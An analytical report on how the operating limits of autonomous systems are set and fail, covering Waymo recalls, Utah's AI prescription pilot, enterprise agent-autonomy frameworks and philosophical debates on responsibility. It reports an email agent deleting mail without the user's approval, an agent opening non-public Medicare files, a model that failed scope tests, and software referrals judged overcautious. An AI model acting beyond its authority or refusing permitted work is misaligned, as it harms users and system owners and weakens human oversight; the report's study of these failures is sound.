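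The car had recognised that it should defer to the officer and had correctly interpreted the signal to stop, but its software dropped the instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. A human driver would normally assume that "stop" still applied until the officer gave a new signal. Waymo identified this as the only collision connected with the fault. It finished updating its cars on 6 November, about six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

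### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025, and by the following autumn it did so in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Roadworks change the boundary of that domain from night to night, and a row of cones may be the only sign that a lane open the day before now has workers in it.

The problem first appeared in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. A passenger in another May incident told CBS News that his car had sped up despite the signs and lights (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

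NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which the aim of not obstructing a bus overrode the duty to wait for it. A recall in May over flooded roads also concerned what a car did after it had detected a problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that they might not be able to cross. Better sensors would not have been enough in such cases, because the car already had the information it needed but gave it too little weight.

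Waymo stopped freeway trips in May, started updating the software on 16 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The update made cars better at recognising construction zones and slowed them when they might be in one. The company also made more remote assistance available for cars that had entered a construction zone.

It happened again between 1 October and 6 November, when eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes because they failed to identify closures marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the domain to keep its cars away from such closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into a construction area marked with cones. Tiền Phong reports that none of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury.

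Some of the 11 entries may be the same failure repeated. Cars that run the same software and meet the same cones are likely to make the same mistake, as the seven cars in May probably did. That makes a single badly marked closure more dangerous than it would be with human drivers, who are less likely to all misread it the same way.

The failure on 9 November shows how hard it is to narrow a domain when the excluded places keep moving. A company can keep cars away from a planned closure if it knows where and when the closure will be. But if workers put the cones somewhere else, or close a lane at short notice, the car has to recognise the closure by itself. Barring the cars from all freeways is a much cruder limit, but the company needs only a map to enforce it.

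California's DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It said that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones, even after an earlier restriction and corrective measures. It cited an incident in which three cars entered a closure near Burlingame, and another on 6 November in which a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a *traffic break*, when police cars deliberately slow all the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to make it slow down, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

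The ban applies only in California, but Waymo suspended its freeway rides in every other market too. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for the closed lanes and one for officers' hand signals. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Waymo had only a temporary remedy for the closed lanes and was still working on a permanent one. California will keep the ban until the company demonstrates that its corrections work.

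Remote help is also less useful on a freeway. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 280 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer, and stopping in the lane to wait is dangerous. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* makes a similar point about speed. It also reports that Koopman thinks the cars mishandle details such as a gap between two cones because Waymo has moved from rules written by engineers to software that learns from examples. That would fit the reports of cars driving between cones, but Koopman is an outsider, and Waymo's June filing doesn't mention this explanation.

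### AI agents outside their authority

An AI agent lost an instruction much as the car did at the intersection with the police officer. In February 2026 a user asked an agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but it started deleting mail from her real one.

By her account, the real inbox was so large that the agent's software condensed the conversation to fit the amount of text the model could process at once, and the condensed version left out her instruction to wait. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to get to the computer it was running on.

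The test used the right task and the right instruction, but far too little mail to expose the problem. A user could easily mistake such a test for good evidence, because a bigger inbox doesn't seem like a different domain. The only safeguard was an instruction to ask for approval, which the software could discard along with other parts of the conversation. Withholding the agent's permission to delete mail would have worked no matter how much the software discarded.

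Agents can also cross a boundary set by someone other than their principal. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The owner of such a system doesn't give the agent its task, so it can't rely on being asked for approval, or even on knowing that an agent is at work. It depends on the agent to respect a limit, or on a barrier that the agent can't get past.

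### How the failures differ

The table compares the cases in which enough is known about the sequence of events.

| Case | Domain | What took the system to its boundary | Whom or what it depended on | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | City streets | A pedestrian under the car after a crash | Its own fallback | Harmful fallback |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | City streets | A bus that the car seemed to be obstructing | Its own software | Wrong priority |
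| School bus, January 2026 | City streets | Doubt about the bus's signals | One remote assistant | Wrong help |
| Power cut, 2025 | City streets, including dark traffic lights | Many dark lights at once | Remote staff, then people on the street | Overloaded help |
| Police officer, 2026 | City streets | Traffic that hid the officer | The officer's earlier signal | Lost instruction |
| Freeways, autumn 2026 | Freeways in five areas | Lanes closed for roadworks | Its own software and Waymo's restrictions | Unrecognised boundary |
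| Email agent, 2026 | Suggestions only, until the user approved | An inbox much larger than the test one | The user | Lost instruction |

The power cut is the only case in which more remote staff would clearly have helped. In most of the others, the system didn't detect that it needed help, and in Austin it got help quickly enough but the answer was wrong. The number of available assistants is therefore a poor measure of how well a company has prepared for the boundary.

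The remedies also differ in how much they rely on people. Waymo let its cars request help from remote staff less often after the power cut, but gave those staff more scope to help after the first freeway incidents. Both changes make sense for the failures that prompted them, but fewer requests leave more decisions to software that may misread the scene, and more requests would lengthen the queue in the next citywide emergency.

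Even stopping, the simplest fallback, is safe only in some places. The Cruise taxi would not have dragged the pedestrian, and the Waymo in Austin would not have passed the bus, if they had stayed where they were. But in San Francisco, cars that stayed where they were held up an ambulance.

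## How domains are set, widened and narrowed in deployment

Before a machine acts alone, someone has to write down its domain, arrange to monitor whether the domain's conditions hold, choose a fallback for when they don't, and name a person to oversee the machine. Later, someone has to decide whether there is enough evidence to widen the domain. The car industry has detailed standards for writing down a domain, and a medical scheme in Utah includes an attempt to widen one in stages. Companies that use AI agents are still working out most of these steps.

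### Writing a domain that software can check

A rule that a car may drive only "in good weather" is too vague to apply because it doesn't specify how much rain is too much. The British standards body BSI addressed this in PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). It sorts driving conditions into scenery (such as roads, junctions and tunnels), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (traffic and the car's own speed). It requires rainfall to be given in millimetres per hour and wind in metres per second.

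Limits are safer written as numbers than as words, because the words cover wide ranges. On the scale PAS 1883 suggests, "heavy rain" is anything from 7.6 to 50 mm an hour. One of its examples, a trial in London's Olympic park, allowed rain of up to 10 mm an hour. A limit of "heavy rain" would have allowed up to five times as much.

A rainfall limit also needs a time period and an area. Rain that averages 10 mm an hour over several kilometres can include a much heavier burst where the car is, so PAS 1883 requires both.

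The limit on one condition can depend on another. For example, a car might be allowed to drive at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. A checklist with one answer per condition can't easily express that, so PAS 1883 also shows how to write a domain in sentences that begin "we allow" or "we do not allow".

Domain definitions can still contain mistakes. A sample domain in PAS 1883 allows curves with a radius below 1/500 of a metre (two millimetres). BSI presumably meant a *curvature* of up to 1/500 per metre, or a radius of at least 500 metres. An engineer would probably recognise the error, but a program that applied the text literally would exclude every bend in the road.

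PAS 1883 became the basis for an international standard, ISO 34503, and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to implementing it. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) distinguishes the ODD from two other sets of conditions. The *target operational domain* is the conditions the car may meet where a company wants to use it, and the *current operational domain* is the conditions around the car at a given moment. Suppose a company designs a car for up to 10 mm of rain an hour and wants to use it in a city that gets 30 mm an hour several times a year. By comparing the ODD with the city's weather before launch, the company can see that the car will need a fallback for storms. Once the car is in use, comparing the ODD with the current rainfall shows when to use that fallback.

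ISO accepts that no written operational design domain (ODD) can cover everything a car may meet. It therefore calls for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre when the car crosses it, and recommends testing the car outside its ODD as well as inside.

ASAM, an association that writes standards for automotive software, released OpenODD, a computer-readable format for such rules (ASAM, 2025). An earlier ASAM concept paper lists what engineers want to do with the format, including comparing two versions of a domain to find which test scenarios the change adds. For example, a company that raises its rain limit from 10 to 20 mm an hour can see which tests it now has to run.

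These standards are much better for describing operating conditions than for detecting them. PAS 1883 requires the system to monitor its conditions, but neither it nor ISO 34503 explains how. A company can use PAS 1883's list to exclude roadworks in one line, but that wouldn't have helped Waymo's cars recognise the closed freeway lanes.

The description is also hard for anyone outside the company to check. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, holds that a third party can't discover a car's complete ODD by testing it. AVSC (2020) therefore makes the manufacturer responsible for describing the ODD in enough detail for customers, regulators and road operators. That is reasonable, but regulators then depend on the manufacturer for an accurate account of the limits.

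### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits the software to renewing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only for drugs a licensed provider has already prescribed. It can't start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment plan. It can renew about 190 drugs for long-term use, such as those for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes.

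Medical Economics (2026) gives the main exclusions:

- controlled substances;
- pain medications;
- drugs for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD);
- injectables;
- drugs that require regular laboratory monitoring.

Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* adds short courses of antibiotics to the list of exclusions. Most of these exclusions make sense as a way to limit harm, because some of the drugs are open to abuse and others can't be renewed safely from a questionnaire alone.

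A patient answers questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. The software checks the patient's prescription history and looks for drug interactions, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a doctor.

Doctors check the early decisions of the prescription-renewal software used in Utah before it acts alone, but accounts differ on how many. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), both citing Politico, put the number at the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Healthesystems instead describes a first phase of 250 patients in total, followed by 1,000 more whose renewals doctors review afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that reviewers will later check a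 random sample of about 10%.

If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals of one class of drug, the true error rate for that class would probably be below 1.2% (at 95% confidence). If the 250 were spread evenly over ten classes, each class would have only 25, and an error rate of 11% in any one of them could go unnoticed. The count sets only how much evidence to collect, so someone also has to decide how many disagreements are too many.

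TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

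Out of 1,000 requests, that would be about 65 renewals that the software would have sent to a pharmacy when a doctor wanted more information, and about 87 unnecessary referrals. The 65 renewals aren't necessarily harmful, since the missing test might have come back normal. But they are more worrying than the referrals, because nobody would check them beforehand once the software acts alone. Utah's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

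Before the pilot, Doctronic told regulators that its software matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, which the company had reviewed itself. Urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, so the 91% for renewals doesn't contradict that figure, but it shows why Utah needed results from renewals themselves. Those results are still weak evidence because, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has begun an independent review.

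Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a doctor. Insurance can compensate a patient, and an insurer that expects expensive claims may press for a narrower domain, but being insured isn't evidence that the software is safe.

The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after it was made. On 20 April it strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). It objected that a renewal requires someone to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor was approving every renewal during the first phase. That answers the worry about current patients but not about the later phases, when doctors will no longer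 approve renewals in advance.

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also considers whether to tighten the conditions by requiring the software to have the patient's health record from an in-person provider. It compares this requirement with the information doctors normally have when they renew a prescription. If doctors often renew without the full record, requiring it would hold the software to a higher standard. But a doctor who knows the patient may remember something that is missing from both the questionnaire and the prescription history.

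Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. In Utah, a new version of the software could make decisions differently without adding any drugs to the list that defines its domain. The evidence supporting its use in that domain would then have come from an earlier version.

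### What an agent can do and what it may do

Prescription software has an obvious list of drugs to restrict. For general-purpose agents, companies first have to separate what the agent is able to do from what they will let it do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work, does this. They rate an agent's capability from C1 to C5, and then choose one of five *allowed autonomy levels*:

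1. **A1, hands on:** the agent does a single limited task when a person calls it.
2. **A2, instructions on:** it gives advice, and people do everything else.
3. **A3, eyes on:** it acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to reverse them or some other safeguard.
4. **A4, mind on:** people set goals and limits but don't approve each step.
5. **A5, mind off:** people set policies, and the agent makes the decisions within them.

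Capability sets the highest level a company may consider. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, the company considers a lower one, and if even A1 is too risky, it redesigns the application. Feng and colleagues also treat the level of autonomy as a choice, but they don't include a procedure for deciding how much autonomy the risks allow.

ExxonMobil runs two of its systems one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work without step-by-step supervision (C4), but a faulty repair can corrupt other data, so a person supervises it and approves consequential actions (A3). The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks (C3) but only gives advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is installed down a well.

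The rating applies to the whole system. In the data system, each component agent is at C3, but together they can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, which makes the system C4. A company that approved each agent separately could therefore end up running a C4 system that nobody had approved.

Zheng and colleagues say the two deployments demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively. But they report no error rates or accident figures, and no comparison with the systems at a higher level, so the examples show only that a company can apply the framework. They also describe the data repairs as reversible, but they warn that a bad repair can introduce errors silently, and people can reverse a repair only if they notice that it went wrong.

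The framework lets a company raise or lower the allowed level without rating the agent's capability again. This makes narrowing easy: a manager worried about an A3 system can return it to an advice-only role while someone investigates.

### Removing a checkpoint

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) offers public bodies and other regulated organisations more detailed ways to adjust a domain. A *checkpoint* always pauses the work at the same step so that a person can review it. An *escalation* pauses the work only when the agent decides it needs help. The organisation can also hand a step to a specialised agent instead of a person.

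Other methods restrict the agent's tools. A company deploying an email agent can withhold the tool for sending mail. It can *fence* the tool so that it accepts only colleagues' addresses, whatever address the model enters. Or it can *stage* each message as a draft that a person must send.

In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent at a public organisation reads incoming documents, decides which department should handle each one, and emails it there. At first, an expert confirmed each choice before the email went out. As the classification became more accurate, the designers dropped this checkpoint, and the agent now asks an expert only when its confidence is low.

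In principle, this widening was based on evidence. But Safin and Balta give neither the error rate nor the threshold that justified it, so nobody else can judge whether the decision was right. The new arrangement also won't catch mistakes that the agent makes confidently. The designers relied on recipients to catch those and treated the emails as reversible. That works for an ordinary invoice sent to the wrong department, but if a document contains someone's medical details, the wrong people may have read it before anyone corrects the mistake.

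Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives companies similar advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026. The framework has four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help end users act responsibly. It recommends restricting which tools and data an agent can reach, and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also tells companies to check whether human oversight still works, because people tend to over-trust a system that has been reliable.

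A company is more likely to skip that last piece of advice than the rest, because an approval looks the same in the records whether or not the person read the request. The framework is guidance rather than law, and each company still has to decide which actions are important enough for a checkpoint.

### A specification for an email agent

The table applies these ideas to the email agent that answers a manager's routine meeting requests. The numbers are illustrative.

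| Part | Specification | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Read one mailbox and calendar; accept, decline or suggest times for internal meetings of up to an hour; save other replies as drafts | Access rights and a fenced sending tool |
| Actions that need approval | Move or cancel a meeting; write to anyone outside the company; send an attachment | The sending and calendar tools hold the action until the manager approves |
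| Forbidden actions | Delete or forward mail; change its own access | The agent has no tool for these |
| Conditions | Everyone invited is in the company directory; the calendar is up to date; the manager or a deputy is working that day | Automatic checks before each action |
| Stop triggers | A condition fails; the agent sends more than 20 messages in an hour; the manager corrects two replies in a week; the software or model changes | A monitor separate from the agent |
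| Fallback | Finish or undo any half-done change, save everything else as drafts and notify the manager | The calendar tool records each change so that it can reverse it |
| Responsible person | The manager approves actions; a named deputy covers absences; a named administrator can cut off access | Staff rota |
| Evidence needed to move internal meetings alone | 300 proposed moves, checked by someone who reads the whole thread, with no serious mistakes | The administrator changes the access rights only after seeing the results |

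No row depends on the agent remembering an instruction, but the rows don't cover every case. It is easy to check against a directory whether a meeting is internal, but an internal meeting may be about a dismissal, and access rights can't be used to identify it as one the agent should leave alone.

If the agent makes no serious mistakes in 300 proposed meeting moves, its true rate of serious mistakes is probably below 1%. At ten proposals a week, checking 300 takes about seven months, which many managers would consider far too long for a calendar. They could speed it up by testing the agent on old requests, although that won't show how colleagues respond to it. Or they could accept a weaker standard for internal meetings, because a wrongly moved one is usually easy to fix. For client meetings, checking all 300 might well be worth the wait.

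Evidence that an agent handles one kind of action well doesn't automatically justify letting it take another kind alone. An agent that has moved 300 internal meetings correctly hasn't shown that it knows which clients would be offended by having a meeting moved.

### Narrowing before release

A developer can also narrow a domain before the public uses the system. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

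Shelving a release is a blunt way to narrow a model's domain, since it also withholds all the harmless uses. OpenAI could instead release the model with fewer tools, but customers connect a general-purpose model to their own email, files and live systems, and OpenAI could not rely on every customer to set suitable limits. If the model doesn't reliably follow instructions about scope, much of the safety would depend on limits that OpenAI doesn't control.

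The decision also shows the value of separating capability from permission. A more capable model would normally be a candidate for a wider domain, but these tests measured something other than capability, and their results supported a narrower one.

### Too many requests or too few

Narrow domains can flood people with requests. An agent that asks about everything saves little work, and several of the experiments on human oversight suggest that people may approve its requests without reading them. Safin and Balta also warn that frequent or vague escalations erode trust.

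The opposite risk is that people widen a domain by habit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. They gave it more freedom because they had got used to it, without anyone having tested it on their projects and decided that it was ready.

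But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching for trouble and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, and watching may be a better use of their attention than approving hundreds of actions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so users weren't the only check.

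The figures don't show whether the extra freedom was safe. People who had bad experiences may have stopped using the agent before reaching 750 sessions, which would leave the more trusting users. People also interrupt an agent only after it has started, which is fine when it is drafting code but too late if it has already deleted a database.

Widening by habit seems the more dangerous of the two, mainly because it is harder to notice than an excess of requests, which people complain about. A person who is tired of requests may also switch them all off at once, so a domain that is too narrow on paper can become far too wide in practice.

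It is therefore better to remove unnecessary requests deliberately, starting with actions that are easy to undo. Suppose the email agent asks its manager 40 questions a day, 35 of them about internal meetings. If it handled those 35 alone and got 1% wrong, it would make a small mistake about every three days, and the manager would have only five requests a day to read carefully. Permission to act alone could also expire after a few months or when the model changes, unless someone renews it.

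Before the company widens the domain because of a long run of approvals, it can check that the manager still reads the requests. It can occasionally insert a clearly wrong proposal, with the sending tool set to block it. If the manager approves that proposal too, the other approvals are very weak evidence for widening the domain.

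## Arguments about responsibility for a partly autonomous system

When a manager approves an agent's bad proposal without reading it, most people would blame the manager. It is harder to know whom to blame when a machine acts alone and does something nobody expected. Some philosophers argue that in such cases it may not be fair to blame anyone. Others reply that if the machine's domain is restricted, someone can fairly be blamed, because someone chose the domain and released the machine into it. The dispute is about moral responsibility, which can differ from legal liability, since a court may make a company pay for harm that was nobody's fault.

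### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with responsibility for ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a device will do, so people can decide how to use it and become responsible for the results. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If a candle burns down the house during normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode.

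Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns during use. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on records it made after landing.

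The argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control to prevent it.
2. Some machines behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can fully predict or control.
3. The machine itself can't bear the blame.
4. So these machines can do harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

Sparrow (2007) applies this reasoning to war in *Killer Robots*. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft with advanced artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. The programmers also can't determine what it does once it learns from experience, just as parents can't determine what their grown children do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would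 make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people took seriously.

Sparrow also argues that respect for the enemy in war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, so it would be unethical to use a weapon if nobody could be answerable for the deaths it causes. Blaming the officer anyway would meet this requirement but would be unjust to the officer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to bear the blame themselves.

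This conclusion doesn't cover every autonomous weapon. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will miss, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow treats the autonomous weapons of 2007 the same way, and thinks the problem arises only as machines begin to choose their own targets more fully. Matthias's strongest examples are machines that keep learning while they work, so a taxi whose software changes only when the company releases a new version is closer to the artillery than to the Mars vehicle.

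The weakest step is the one about prediction, because predicting a particular error is different from predicting that errors of that kind will happen. Matthias considers this objection and rejects it because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't rule out a mistake by one of them. But people blame a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child, even though the driver couldn't have known which child would run out. A company that knows its system will sometimes make a certain mistake, and could cheaply prevent it, seems to be in much the same position. That leaves a responsibility gap only for harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected.

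### Control exercised beforehand

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can control a weapon even if nobody can intervene after launch. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the *policy loop*, in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out. For Wood, human control of the policy loop is what matters.

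Some limits on a weapon are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one with a single grenade can't bring down a tall building. Other limits depend on the user's knowledge. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A user who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The user can also require matching readings from several sensors before it fires.

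If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood holds the user responsible, because the user knew of the risk and took it. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building is in the same position.

On this view, adding a person to approve each step doesn't necessarily add control. Wood contrasts *will-extending* systems, which carry out people's decisions, with *will-offloading* systems, to which people hand over their decisions. Software that recommends targets can become will-offloading if soldiers get used to accepting its recommendations, even though a person approves every strike. The approval experiments with AI agents make this plausible.

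Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has also called on states to set limits in advance on the types of target such weapons may attack, and on the area, duration and scale of their use. It goes further than Wood in wanting people to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off in time. It also wants states to ban those that target people or have effects that are too unpredictable.

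Governments have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for years in a group of experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Wood, the group's 2025 draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" and requires a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. The draft had not become a treaty, and the group was due to report to the convention's review conference in 2026.

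Controlling a machine beforehand works only if it behaves predictably enough inside its domain. Wood accepts this, and assumes that users understand their systems and that the systems don't learn in the field. But a maker's update can also change the machine, as when a new software release led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses. The company therefore has to repeat this control with every release.

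The machine also has to stay within the boundary. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes even after the company had restricted them to avoid such closures. People gain very little control by setting a limit that the machine can't recognise, or by giving an AI agent an instruction that it may misread or lose. Wood's argument is therefore most convincing for limits that hold whatever the machine does, such as a small fuel tank or the lack of a password.

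Someone may still be responsible when the boundary fails. After the freeway incidents in spring, Waymo knew that its cars could miss a closure, and it chose to send them back onto freeways. When a known kind of failure happens again, it is easier to trace to a decision like that.

The size of the domain also affects how much the people who set its limits can foresee. The weapon user Wood describes sets limits for one attack, in one place, perhaps for an hour, whereas a taxi company sets them for thousands of trips across a city, so its managers can foresee much less about any one trip. Wood recognises that users need more precautions as a weapon travels further and runs for longer.

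Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, offers a version of the reply that relies less on prediction. When people delegate a task to a machine, what it does is attributable to them, even if they can't foresee or control it at the time. These people include whoever delegates the task on the spot and those who designed, limited and approved the system earlier. Whether they deserve blame is a separate question. They do if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the machine didn't justify the risk to others. This closes most of the gap, but the standard is demanding, because careful people may deserve blame for a harm they had no way to foresee.

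### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons. Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined it when he urged the British government to require such control over individual attacks. Wood objects that this requirement would rule out defences that few people oppose, such as anti-missile systems that often fire without human approval.

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the phrase into a theory with two conditions:

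- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** people can always trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or operation, who has a proper moral understanding of it.

Neither condition requires anyone to be at the controls, and someone who is may not meet them, for example if they press a button on request without knowing what it will do.

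Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven conclude that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they can't follow the reasoning that the laws of war require. Wood thinks the condition is too strict. If somebody forgets to raise the office thermostat before a visit from a colleague who gets ill in the cold, the thermostat doesn't respond to the colleague's needs. Wood still considers it under human control, since the person who set it simply forgot something.

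Wood is right that somebody is still responsible for the cold office. But Wood's idea of control is very broad. It counts a person who fires a gun blindly into the air as controlling the gun, and using it with gross negligence. Control in this sense helps to identify whom to blame but is little help in judging whether the system is fit to use, for which the tracking condition is more useful.

A restricted domain can make tracking easier. A weapon that can't recognise bulldozers doesn't need to if there are none nearby. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, make the domain the first of four properties that developers should aim for:

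1. The system has an explicitly defined domain of morally loaded situations in which it should operate.
2. The people and the AI agents involved have appropriate and compatible representations of the situation and of each other.
3. A person's responsibility matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

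An ordinary operational design domain, defined by conditions such as rainfall limits and road types, doesn't distinguish a street with a stopped school bus from the same street ten minutes later, although a mistake would matter far more while children are crossing. A developer who listed morally loaded situations would have to specify what the car should do about the bus and how it should handle uncertainty.

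### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents with automated systems, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, and so protects the system, despite having had little control over it.

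This is especially likely at the boundary of a domain, because control passes to a person there. The person's action, or failure to act, is then the last event before the harm. The decisions that made the harm likely, such as how much warning to give, may be years old and much less visible.

Porter imagines a self-driving car on a street where trees cast striped shadows. The car detects a child late and tells its owner to take over, but she has too little time to respond, and the car hits the child. A log of the crash would show that the car requested a takeover and the owner didn't respond in time. Anyone who knows the takeover experiments could have predicted that she wouldn't, so it would be wrong to blame her based on the log.

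Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, summarises three roles that Amoroso and Tamburrini give to people who control weapons. They should step in when the weapon malfunctions, make it possible to attribute responsibility, and keep decisions about people's lives, bodies and property in human hands. A company can easily provide somebody to hold responsible without giving that person the time or information to perform the other two roles, which makes the person a "crumple zone" who takes the blame for failures they could not prevent.

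But some operators close to a failure are not scapegoats, because they had a clear view and plenty of time to act and were careless anyway. Elish's idea is a reason to find out how much control a person had before blaming them.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous robot does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about injustice, because the person has agreed. The arrangement seems reasonable for a general or a chief executive who could have refused to use the robot. But if a junior employee had to sign the same promise to keep a job, the company would only be using the employee to absorb the blame.

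### Whether a machine can share the blame

Sparrow argues that machines shouldn't be blamed because they can't suffer punishment. Bryson's reason, in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, is that the moral agents of a society assign responsibility to one another as peers, and robots are not peers. Bryson also warns that companies often use AI to blur who is accountable. Battaglia's reason is that a responsible person can recognise others as equals, give them reasons, and respond to blame with a justification or remorse. On this view, a chatbot can produce an apology without taking part in the relationship that gives an apology its meaning.

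Deborah Johnson, whose work Tollon discusses in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, accepts that machines can matter morally but denies that they can be moral agents. A traffic light and a traffic officer can do the same job at a junction, but on her view only the officer chooses freely how to act. Tollon objects that her argument depends on whether people have free will, which philosophers have debated for centuries without agreement. This is a good objection to Johnson's argument, but it doesn't affect Bryson's or Battaglia's, or show that any machine is a moral agent.

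Porter, by contrast, cautiously argues that although today's systems aren't moral agents, a future system might learn to act out of genuine regard for others and could then bear a small share of responsibility. The people who delegated to it would still bear theirs, much as an employer can share responsibility with an employee, so a company couldn't escape blame by blaming its machine.

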